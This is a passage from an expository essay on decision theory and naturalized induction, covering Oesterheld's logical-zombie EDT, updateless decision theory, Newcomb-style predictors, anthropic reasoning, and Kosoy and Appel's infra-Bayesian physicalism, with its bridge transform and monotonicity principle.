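It shows up in One Button Per World, where pressing changes Dee's expectation by ½*c*₁ − 25*c*₂, or −24.5 if both agents copy the logical zombie. Oesterheld writes that LZEDT never presses here, even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of it. "Never" is slightly too strong, because if nothing in world 2 varied with Dee's choice, *c*₂ would be zero and she would gain by pressing. The case is more troubling if world 2 contains no instance of Dee but has a clockwork arm that presses the button whenever her program would. The arm is clearly not Dee, so she can tell from her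 own existence that world 1 is the actual one, and pressing would gain her 1. Under LZEDT she still refrains, to avoid a loss in world 2, which she has every reason to rule out.

An engineer who had to write Dee's program before knowing which world was actual would want her to refrain. Oesterheld thinks this sort of precommitment is the best justification for ordinary updatelessness. But Dee can't have committed herself to anything before she existed, so the justification has to come from the engineer's point of view, and it isn't obvious why Dee should adopt that point of view.

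Oesterheld names two smaller problems with LZEDT. One is that he is unsure what it does in Coin Flip Creation, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor leaves $1,000 in plain view next to a closed box, which contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to take just the closed box. In the variant, a coin toss before the agent's creation determines both what the agent will choose and whether the million is there. Ordinary evidential decision theory seems to him to handle this case correctly. LZEDT is harder to apply because the toss determines which algorithm the agent has, so it is hard to say which one the logical zombie should run.

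LZEDT also inherits the "5-and-10 problem". Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and is already certain that she will take the five. She then assigns probability zero to taking the ten, so P(*w* | *Z* = "take the ten") is undefined, and the formula does not stop her from expecting a disaster if she takes the ten.

Oesterheld ended up undecided about LZEDT. He liked that it avoids bridges and is updateless without having to modify itself, but suggested that it might just be a very bad bridge, one that matches the agent to a fiction instead of its real instances.

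### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), replied that the original version already handled naturalized induction this way. He had meant UDT as a variant of evidential decision theory in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain map from inputs to outputs. He said LZEDT seemed more complicated and asked what further problems it solved.

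A UDT agent in effect chooses a function. Suppose one copy of Dee receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and they win only if one answers "A" and the other "B". If Dee considers only what to do on seeing a 1, she has no reason to prefer either letter. If she chooses a function from numbers to letters, she can settle on "A for 1, B for 2". In later versions of UDT, agents choose functions explicitly. LZEDT agents don't, and Oesterheld listed this as one difference between the two theories. He also said that LZEDT agents take account of the mathematical facts they have worked out, whereas agents following some versions of UDT ignore even those. He said he knew of no complete formal statement of UDT.

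He agreed that the two theories avoid bridges in the same way, but he thought his reason for wanting to avoid them was new. He believed others had mostly given up ordinary evidential decision theory because of problems that he didn't think refuted it. His own reason was the difficulty of finding oneself in a physical world.

Neither theory answers the reader who objected that without facts about implementation there can be no objectively correct decision theory. LZEDT makes Oesterheld's comparison of decision theories to priors literal, because Dee's choice now depends on her prior beliefs about how agent 2's behaviour is related to her own. The reader argued that some priors are simply correct, such as giving each of three possibilities a probability of one third when there is no reason to favour any. This is hard to apply to Dee, because someone would first have to say what the equally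 likely possibilities are, and agent 2's behaviour might be related to hers in many ways.

Oesterheld also wondered whether it would be more reasonable to keep ordinary evidential decision theory and treat anything that could be oneself as oneself. He discussed bridges again in the October post that Treutlein shared.

For a choice that Dee makes once, a simple behaviourist bridge would treat two computations without inputs as the same if she believes they give the same output. This works well enough while she is still deciding, because she has reason to expect a match only from processes whose behaviour is correlated with hers. Once she knows she will press, every sign that reads "press" has the same output as her decision, so the bridge would count those signs as Dee too. She would also need an interpretation map to determine which marks or movements count as "press".

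### A predictor with a cheap rule

Suppose Dee faces Newcomb's problem. Years ago, everyone filled in a form saying whether they would take one box or two. The predictor looks up each person's answer and predicts the same choice. This rule takes little computation, and it is right for 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both.

If Dee has forgotten what she ticked, an evidential calculation gives:

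- closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

Dee should take only the closed box, and an accuracy just above 50.05 per cent would have been enough to justify that choice. If half of all people make each choice, the correlation between tick and choice is 0.98, so by the output-correlation criterion a tick on an old form comes close to implementing her decision.

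Now suppose she remembers ticking "two". She already knows what the predictor expected, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both boxes gains her 1,000. The rule is still as accurate across the population, but her choice should rest on the correlation that remains after she accounts for everything she knows.

If Dee follows causal decision theory, she leaves the 1,000 behind only if she thinks she might be part of the prediction. Oesterheld says that taking both boxes gains 1,000 for the real agent but costs a million if one is the simulation. Suppose a second predictor runs a detailed simulation of Dee facing the two boxes, and hardware faults reverse its answer once in a hundred runs. If she is the simulation, taking only the closed box raises the chance that it will hold the million from 1% to 99%, an expected gain of 980,000 for the real Dee. If she thinks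 she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and the simulated Dee wants the real one to have the money, then the expected gain from taking only the closed box instead of both is ½ × 980,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 489,500.

Dee can't make the same calculation when the predictor reads the form. She can see two boxes, and nothing in the reading of a tick corresponds to seeing them, so she can't be the thing that produces the prediction. A causal Dee therefore takes only the closed box when the predictor simulates her and takes both when it reads the form, although the two predictors are equally accurate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that the policy a causal agent would want to have adopted in advance also depends, in general, on how the predictor makes its prediction. One reader of Oesterheld's post recalled Stuart Armstrong's point that it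 shouldn't matter whether someone simulates you or merely predicts you, which an evidential agent can accept but a causal agent can't.

### The claim that predictors are conscious

Anthropics is the study of how to reason about one's own place among possible observers. In the LessWrong thread *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, contributors discussed whether a theory of what follows from an algorithm's output would also answer anthropic questions. One contributor was drawn to the view that any two ways of predicting you equally well are equally instances of you, and hence equally conscious. On this view, it would not matter whether the predictor simulated your physics or reasoned about you more abstractly.

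His main argument was that the view is simpler. A decision theory already needs an account of which processes depend on an agent's choice. The alternative adds a second account, of which processes the agent might *be*, and he couldn't imagine what would settle whether that account was right. He called the view appealing but said he was far from certain of it.

Another contributor objected that a perfect predictor might work from a person's high-level traits without simulating the person in enough detail to produce consciousness. Simplicity, he said, helps us choose between theories that fit the situation, and the theory under discussion might not fit. He then described a box that can only output "true". If a trustworthy source tells you that the box will match your answer, your answer becomes evidence about the box. Someone else with a completely different question could also learn that the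 box will match their answer, and the box would then have both people's experiences at once.

The first contributor replied that he was defending only a weaker claim, that anything linked to you in this way has you somewhere in its computation, if only in its past, because whoever matched the box to you had to work out your answer first. A transcript of a conversation likewise depends on the speaker without being conscious. His critic then imagined a reliable predictor who says that which way you are about to turn your head corresponds to the orbit of a particular asteroid. The first contributor suspected that the predictor had picked the asteroid after predicting the head turn, but admitted that he found the case somewhat difficult. Elsewhere in the thread he said that he had been thinking about which processes one might be, and that he wasn't sure what to say about consciousness itself.

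Little remains of the claim about consciousness. The original version was implausible because the simple rule that reads the tick on Dee's form is right 99 per cent of the time, as is the detailed simulation, so the tick would have to be as conscious as the simulated Dee. The weaker claim doesn't help. Dee did make the tick, but she was filling in a form at the time, and whatever she experienced then ended years before the predictor read it. An equally accurate rule that read one of her genes wouldn't depend on any earlier decision of hers.

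The number of predictions is also a poor guide to the number of minds. The critic pointed out that a predictor can simulate an agent once and use the result for any number of identical games. Suppose a hundred copies of Dee play Newcomb's problem, and a single faultless simulation determines what goes into all their closed boxes. A causal Dee who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 101 gives herself less than a 1 per cent chance of being the simulation, but if she is, her choice fills a hundred boxes. Taking only the closed box gains

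(100 × 1,000,000 − 100 × 1,000) / 101

or about 989,000. The small chance is balanced by the larger stakes, so she doesn't need a hundred simulations to reach the same choice. But if simulations can suffer and this one has a headache, there is one headache in the predictor's computer, not a hundred.

### Three uses of "instance of me"

Dee might have three reasons to ask whether something is an instance of her. She might want to know what her choice is evidence for, where in the world she could be, or how many subjects there are whose experiences matter. Whether the same object counts as an instance of her can depend on which of these she wants to know.

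| | Is Dee's choice evidence about it? | Could it be where Dee is? | Is there reason to count another subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical copy with the same data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A detailed simulation with the same data | Yes | Yes, if she could be a simulation | Disputed |
| A tick on a form she has forgotten | Yes | No | No |
| A duplicate with her data whose choice will depend on a hidden coin toss | No | Yes | Yes |

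Output equivalence is enough for Dee to make an evidential choice if she knows about it and hasn't already learned the output. She doesn't need full equivalence, since a modest correlation can change her decision. An agent who reasons causally also needs to know where she might be.

Estimating one's location depends on matching data, so output equivalence is neither sufficient nor necessary. The tick matches Dee's choice but doesn't see any boxes, while the duplicate sees exactly what she sees and may do something different. An agent who left the duplicate off the list of places she might be, because its output doesn't match hers, would misjudge her evidence.

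People disagree about whether such estimates are needed. The physicist Müller (2024) proposes that the foundations of physics should start from what one should expect to experience next, rather than what is true of the world. One contributor to the LessWrong thread holds the opposite view, that when an algorithm runs in several places, there is no use in asking which one it is.

An example with bets shows what can be said for leaving the question out. A fair coin toss creates one Dee on heads and two identical Dees on tails. Each Dee can buy a ticket for a price *x* that pays 1 if the coin landed tails, and she cares about the total winnings. There are two well-known rules for her probabilities:

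- The self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers like her, so the probability of tails is ⅔. A causal Dee who uses it expects ⅔ − *x* from her own ticket and buys at any price below ⅔.
- The self-sampling assumption leaves the probability of tails at ½. An evidential Dee who uses it also counts the ticket that her copy would buy on tails. She expects ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*, so she too buys below ⅔.

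An updateless Dee, who asks only which policy is best overall, does the second calculation without assigning any probability to being one copy or another. According to one answer in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, these approaches agree fairly generally. They can differ because causal copies can fail to coordinate. For example, two copies might be able to catch a stag together, but if each expects the other to hunt rabbits, both hunt rabbits.

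Dee's buying price depended on her caring about total winnings. If she cared only about her own winnings, the evidential sum with the self-sampling assumption would be ½ − *x*, and she would stop buying at ½. Nothing about the copies or their outputs determines which she should care about. Another contributor to the thread made a similar point about a toss that decides whether a copy of him will exist tomorrow. He could be able to coordinate perfectly with the copy and still not know how to value its well-being.

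Output equivalence, then, isn't enough to decide whose experiences matter. Dee can reasonably let an old tick determine whether she leaves 1,000 on the table without owing the tick any concern, and a stranger whose choices have nothing to do with hers can be in pain. Whether the simulation in the table deserves concern depends on how the disagreements about steps and loops are resolved, and its 99 per cent accuracy doesn't help resolve them.

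### Whether algorithms are basic

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, later questioned the idea that an agent *is* an algorithm. In an exchange on LessWrong, he wrote that he was puzzled by how confident many people there are in an "algorithmic ontology" for decision theory, in which an algorithm makes the choice and that choice settles what happens wherever the algorithm runs. He finds it more plausible that algorithms aren't basic and that people use them to describe physical processes with inputs and outputs.

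We can't use the usual example of cooperating with an exact copy to choose between the two views. Even if Dee and her copy are separate physical beings, Dee will cooperate if she follows evidential decision theory, because her choice is strong evidence about her copy's.

One participant gave a better argument for the algorithmic view. An AI that knows its own source code S can define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". It is unclear how to do the same for a physical object, because even a superintelligent AI couldn't know its own exact physical state. But he admitted that he didn't know how to apply this definition to humans, who don't know their own source code. DiGiovanni replied that "decision" may just be a vague concept, and that a person can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X.

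The source-code definition relies very little on the idea of an algorithm. From "S outputs X" we can infer the output of any other program that provably agrees with S, even if its steps differ. Ann's insertion sort and Bob's merge sort would be interchangeable here. So even people who take algorithms to be basic can make choices without a theory of when two algorithms are the same.

Another participant held that the algorithmic view is simply more general, since algorithms can simulate anything physical. He also argued that in an infinite universe you would eventually meet copies of yourself. DiGiovanni answered that a copy of him isn't him, and that the argument assumes the equivalence it is supposed to establish. He thought that people who use the algorithmic view to support surprising choices are making a substantive claim rather than just being more general. They are claiming that it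 is sensible to regard oneself as an algorithm, over and above one's particular instance in the real world.

His example is Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, in which Dee can see the million. If she is the physical person standing there, the million is hers whatever she does, so she should take the extra 1,000 as well. If she is an algorithm that the predictor also consulted, a policy of taking both boxes would lead the predictor to leave the box empty, so she should leave the 1,000. One Button Per World separates the two views in the same way. As a physical person who knows she is in world 1, Dee presses the button and gains 1. If she regards herself as an algorithm and doesn't update on which world she is in, she doesn't press, because of what the same output would do in world 2.

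## Vanessa Kosoy's formal test for which programs the universe runs

Under Oesterheld's LZEDT, Dee never has to find herself in the world, but she still has to know how likely the agent in room 2 is to press if her own algorithm outputs "press". The theory includes no method for learning this. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a theory of learning in which every hypothesis includes an account of how the physical world depends on what programs output. They also define which programs a world runs, so that an agent who knows her own source code can look for herself in it.

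Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wants to avoid bridge rules between physics and perception because they make hypotheses complicated and favour the observer. Kosoy gave an example in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever its pixels are all black, because that event is simple to describe in terms of its own data. In physical terms, the event involves one camera among many other objects, and a law of nature that depended on it would be extremely contrived.

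### Beliefs about programs and physics

The theory starts with a set of programs whose outputs the agent may not know. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program. Suppose a program prints 1 if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. It prints 1 in some computational universes and 0 in others. Only one output is mathematically possible, but an agent who hasn't done the calculation can't tell which.

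The test also uses a set of physical states, which can be entire histories of the world. A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state. It might include the belief that whatever number appears on Ann's screen is the number her program outputs. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields.

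This joint belief is a set of probability distributions, not a single one. Kosoy and Appel build on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which every belief is such a set and the agent judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. The agent can then have "Knightian uncertainty" about Ann's program, which means that the agent doesn't settle on any probability for its output. In that case, the set contains every way of dividing the probability between the outputs 0 and 1.

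### The bridge transform

Suppose Ann connects her program to a lamp that comes on if the output is 1 and stays off if it is 0. The hypothesis allows two combinations, output 1 with the lamp on and output 0 with the lamp off.

Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical state. In the lamp example, α is {1} if the lamp's state determines that the output is 1, and {0, 1} if the state doesn't determine the output. A program is running if α contains only one possible output for it.

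Now write *y* for the computational universe and *x* for the physical state. A candidate belief θ about the triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- Every triple with a positive probability has *y* in α.
- Take any function *s* that turns computational universes into computational universes. Replace each *y* with *s*(*y*), delete the triples in which *s*(*y*) isn't in α, and then ignore α. The result must be a belief that Θ allows.

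In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (*s* × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every *s*

where (*s* × id)∗ stands for the replacement, χ for the deletion and pr for ignoring α. (Deleting triples can leave a total probability below 1, so the theory allows beliefs whose probabilities sum to less than 1.)

In words, we may change a program's output to anything that α leaves open, and the hypothesis must still allow the same physical state. A program therefore counts as running if the physical state would have to differ when the program's output did. Here are the two candidates for a lamp that is on while the output is 1:

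| Candidate | The lamp copies the output | The lamp is on whatever the output |
|---|---|---|
| α = {0, 1} (not running) | Fails. Changing the output to 0 gives "output 0, lamp on", which the hypothesis rules out | Passes. "Output 0, lamp on" is allowed |
| α = {1} (running) | Passes. Changing the output to 0 deletes the triple | Passes for the same reason |

The program is definitely running with the copying lamp, but it may or may not be running with the other lamp, because both candidates pass. Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

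They also say that the intuition about changing outputs didn't lead them to the definition, and that they justify it mostly by its mathematical properties. So we have reason to check what the definition implies in cases where we have independent opinions.

### From overlap to probability

Suppose Ann's lamp is faulty and shows the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. A lamp that copied the output 80 per cent of the time and followed a fair coin otherwise would behave the same way, since the coin would be right half the time. When the lamp follows the coin, its state doesn't depend on the output, so the program needn't be running.

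Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that the program is *not* running is

1 − *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the physical states expected under the two outputs. For an on-off lamp, *d* is the difference between its chance of being on if the output is 1 and its chance of being on if the output is 0, ignoring the sign. Ann's program is therefore running with a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

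| Lamp | Chance of being on if output is 1 | Chance of being on if output is 0 | Correlation, if both outputs are equally likely | Lowest probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.198 |
| Contrary | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Oesterheld had worried that there was no clear way to turn a joint distribution into a probability that a process implements a program. For this simple case, the theory gives that probability, or at least a lower limit on it. It is also the right sort of number for Dee, because *d* is the absolute value of *a* − *b*, the difference on which her evidential choice depended. The two cases with the same correlation of 0.05 but opposite choices now get different numbers, 0.05 and 0.005.

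The contrary lamp fully satisfies the test because the test depends on whether the physical state would differ, not on which state stands for which output. MacAskill's foreign calculator also counts as running addition, regardless of what its minus sign means. In this respect, the test is less strict than the output-correlation criterion as Oesterheld worded it.

### Programs that always give the same answer

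Ann's program for finding the greatest common divisor of 12 and 42 prints 6 every time, so its output had no variation from which to calculate a correlation. Under the bridge transform, the variation comes from the agent's uncertainty about the answer. An agent who hasn't worked out the answer can believe that Ann's laptop would show 7 if the program's output were 7, so the laptop is running the program. A sign painted with a "6" would still show 6 in that case, so it needn't be running the program.

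When the agent knows the answer, every computational universe she considers assigns 6 to the program, so α can't contain anything else, even in a world that consists only of rocks. The program therefore counts as running everywhere. Kosoy accepted this in a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, writing that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. As a description of the machine, this is no more plausible than the result of using correlation, where looking up the answer could make a machine stop running a program.

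Something similar happens if the agent has an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose she gives each output of the pi program a probability of one half and thinks the lamp is on in either case. Consider the candidate on which α is always {0, 1}, so the program isn't running. If *s* changes both outputs to 1, output 1 becomes certain, but her hypothesis gives it a probability of only one half. The candidate fails, and the program counts as running although the lamp is unrelated to it. This is why Kosoy says the theory needs Knightian uncertainty.

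The test also raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel note that if a hypothesis asserts something about a program's output, the physical state automatically counts as settling it, so what counts as settled seems to depend on what the agent believes. Their tentative answer is that the agent is part of the physical world, so once she has learned the fact, the state of the world records it, and that a second agent who knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree.

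This answer makes agreement between agents more likely, but it doesn't bring the definition closer to the ordinary idea of running a program. If someone has memorized a digit of pi, her brain records the digit, but few people would say that her brain is still calculating it. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open and suggest looking for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree.

### Hypotheses in place of interpretation maps

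Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. She answered that the agent starts with a prior in which "anything goes", including hypotheses with no link between programs and physics, and uses evidence to narrow it down. Each hypothesis therefore specifies which physical states would go with which outputs, so there is no single interpretation map.

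An agent may be unsure, for example, whether Ann's lamp shows the program's output or its opposite. If the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of one half and averages them before applying the bridge transform, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the program outputs, so its link to the program disappears. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and average the results. The program is running under both hypotheses, so the agent can be sure that it is running without knowing which output the light stands for. Bensinger's agent could use the same method when it doesn't know whether positive voltage is a 1 or a 0.

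Under this test, it is harder to count Putnam's rock as running a program. On any ordinary view of rocks, the rock would still be in the same state at 12:03 even if the sorted row of cards were different. So the sorting program needn't be running, and pairing the rock's states with Ann's rows afterwards doesn't change this.

But the definition doesn't exclude a strange hypothesis on which the rock *would* have been in a different state. The natural objection is that this hypothesis is complex, since it has to specify a state of the rock for every possible row, but how much that counts against it depends on the prior. Kosoy said in the interview that the prior should favour simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but that she and Appel hadn't explicitly defined one. The theory therefore turns the problem of choosing a map into the problem of choosing a prior. That is some progress, because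 an agent needs a prior anyway, but it doesn't prove that the unwanted maps will always be rejected.

### The sorting methods again

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss sorting, but we can apply their definition to it, starting with the final rows. An agent who knows that insertion sort and merge sort are both correct considers only computational universes in which they give the same output. Any physical state that determines one output then determines the other, so Ann's and Bob's tables each run both programs. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that if the outputs of some programs are known functions of the outputs of others, the agent can leave out the dependent programs, apply the bridge transform, and work out the missing outputs afterwards.

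The intermediate rows are the outputs of smaller programs. Let program A return the front card in the third row of insertion sort on 4, 3, 2, 1, and let program B return the front card in the third row of merge sort. The correct answers are 2 and 3. Suppose the agent hasn't worked them out and thinks that each could be 2 or 3, independently of the other. She then considers four computational universes, which we can write as (A, B):

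(2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3)

Her hypothesis about Ann's table is that the front card in the third row will be whatever A returns. The card turns out to be a 2. The set α can then be {(2, 2), (2, 3)}, because a 2 at the front is consistent with B returning either 2 or 3. Adding (3, 2) or (3, 3) would fail the test, because A would then return 3 and the front card would have to be a 3. So program A is running on Ann's table, while program B needn't be. On Bob's table, the reverse is true. The bridge transform therefore distinguishes the two methods, even though it treats their final outputs alike.

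This result depends on the agent's ignorance, though. Suppose she understands both methods perfectly but doesn't know the starting row, which will be 4, 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, 4 depending on the output of a third program. If A and B now apply to whichever row comes up, she considers only two computational universes:

| Starting row | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 3 2 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 1 | 1 |

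Ann's table shows the starting row, and that row is enough to tell which of the two universes is actual and therefore what B returns. Program B now counts as running on Ann's table, although nobody there merged anything, and a photograph of the starting row would also have been enough for B to count as running.

The test counts a program as running if its output follows from what the physical state determines together with what the agent already knows about the programs. It doesn't track steps as such. An agent who knows more mathematics will therefore find more programs running on the same table. To distinguish insertion sort from merge sort for a very knowledgeable agent, the test would need a further condition on how the physical process reaches its states.

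### How an agent finds herself

An agent locates herself by applying the test to her own source code. In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that she will see a red room. Given a red room as input, her program outputs either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis implies that the world would look different depending on this output, the universe runs her program on that input, and she should expect to see red.

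Kosoy's test applies to Oesterheld's One Button Per World when world 2 has a clockwork arm that presses the button whenever Dee's program would. If whether to press is the first choice her program ever makes, world 2 runs her program by this test, because its state depends on the program's output. Dee then can't rule out world 2 from the fact that she exists, and her refusal to press no longer looks like a sacrifice for a world she knows to be unreal. However, the test then counts a world with an arm and no Dee as one that runs Dee.

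If Dee has a longer history, Kosoy and Appel add the condition that she takes responsibility for a choice only if the world also runs her program at every earlier stage of the history leading up to it. Without this condition, she would have to worry about simulations that start her with false memories, and she could never learn from her own memories. An arm that reproduces only her latest choice does not meet this condition.

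The test determines only whether the universe runs a program, not how many instances of it there are. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of an agent with a given input or 80, and that the number of copies isn't even well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but the number is less clear if they stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. A red room and a green room are still two different inputs, so a universe can run an agent on both. But if a thousand judges ask Bertha's lookup table the same questions and get the same groans, there aren't a thousand instances to count.

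### The monotonicity principle

The theory expresses an agent's preferences as a loss, which depends on what programs output and which of them are running. The agent tries to make the loss as small as possible.

Suppose a program amounts to a person in agony, and an agent's loss is 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. She finds the computer running it and switches it off. But, as with the lamp that is always on, she can't be certain that the program isn't running in some finer detail of the world. Since she judges options by the worst case, she still counts the loss as 10, the same as if she had left the computer on.

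Now suppose the program is a happy person, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't. While the agent has no evidence of the program, the worst case is that it isn't running, for a loss of 10. If she starts it, she can be certain it is running, and the loss falls to 0. So she has a reason to create the happy person but no reason to stop the agony.

In general, the theory gives the same results as if the agent never preferred fewer running programs to more. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent who cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one:

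- *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red) and *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green)
- *L*(red) ≥ *L*(both) and *L*(green) ≥ *L*(both)

The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a world unconnected to this one can never make things worse overall. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and additional copies of her never do harm. Kosoy and Appel suggest that such an agent's total loss should equal the lowest loss among her copies. If three copies have losses of 2, 50 and 90, the total loss is 2. They concede that this formula is somewhat arbitrary, but any replacement would have to obey the same principle.

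This is a serious defect in a theory that someone might use to find where suffering occurs. An agent could identify every program that amounts to a person in pain and still be unable to prefer that any of them stop. Filan raised this with Kosoy, using the example of a happy man and an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. She agreed that the agent can't want the happy man's program to run and the other person's not to, and called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

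Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists because evolution never required them to be. This may explain why we have preferences that violate the principle, but it doesn't show that we would be wrong to keep them.

The second is that something is wrong with the formalism. One could keep only the candidates in which as few programs as possible are running. A lamp that is always on would then show that Ann's program is definitely not running, but a more detailed description of the lamp's atoms might show that the program is running. The added detail would contradict the agent's earlier conclusion instead of refining it, and Kosoy and Appel expect this to interfere with learning.

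The third response is that nobody can be certain what follows death. An agent who seems to prefer death to a terrible life might give some probability to an afterlife. This makes the preference formally possible, but it poorly describes someone who wants an end to pain and expects nothing afterwards. The fourth response is to accept the consequences.

They also considered an AI that adopts its user's preferences but obeys the principle. They thought it would usually do nearly as well as the user could want, because it would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse. But they noted an exception for an AI looking for a compromise between several users. It might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain things Bob considers atrocities. The AI would overrate this solution because it wouldn't count what Bob finds horrible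 in Alice's world against the benefits of his own.

In a review about a year after the original post, Kosoy wrote that the conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the theory and that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". The theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that, with some further assumptions, infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle even without physicalism, because an infra-Bayesian agent reasons as though a malevolent deity called Murphy controlled the world. If this is right, changing the bridge transform may not be enough to resolve the conflict.

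*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. Agents in the revised theory can have preferences that the original excluded, such as wanting a particular program not to run.

### What the theory assumes about experience

Kosoy and Appel define an agent's "experienced histories" as the sequences of observations and actions on which the universe runs the agent's code. Experience in this sense is data, and the definition does not depend on whether receiving the data feels like anything.

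Kosoy and Appel adopt what they call a computationalist stance, on which value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. Kosoy told Filan that anyone who accepts the theory must accept that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. If one universe runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical world, while another runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum one, the agent can't prefer one universe because its physics is the real one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states the view more strongly, claiming that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way.

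This is a premise of the theory, so the theory can't be evidence for it. A supporter of integrated information theory will say that Ann's lamp with a loop and Bob's row of gates could differ in a way that matters, even if they determine the outputs of all the same programs, and the bridge transform gives her no reason to change her mind.

People who accept the premise still have to decide which program a person in pain is. It could be a program that takes in questions and returns groans, in which case Block's table would run it. It could also be a large collection of smaller programs, one for each step in the person's brain. An agent who didn't know how those steps were related to the groans might then find that the table doesn't determine the outputs of most of these programs. Kosoy said that an agent can care about a computation "which is a person suffering", but the theory doesn't specify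 which computations qualify.
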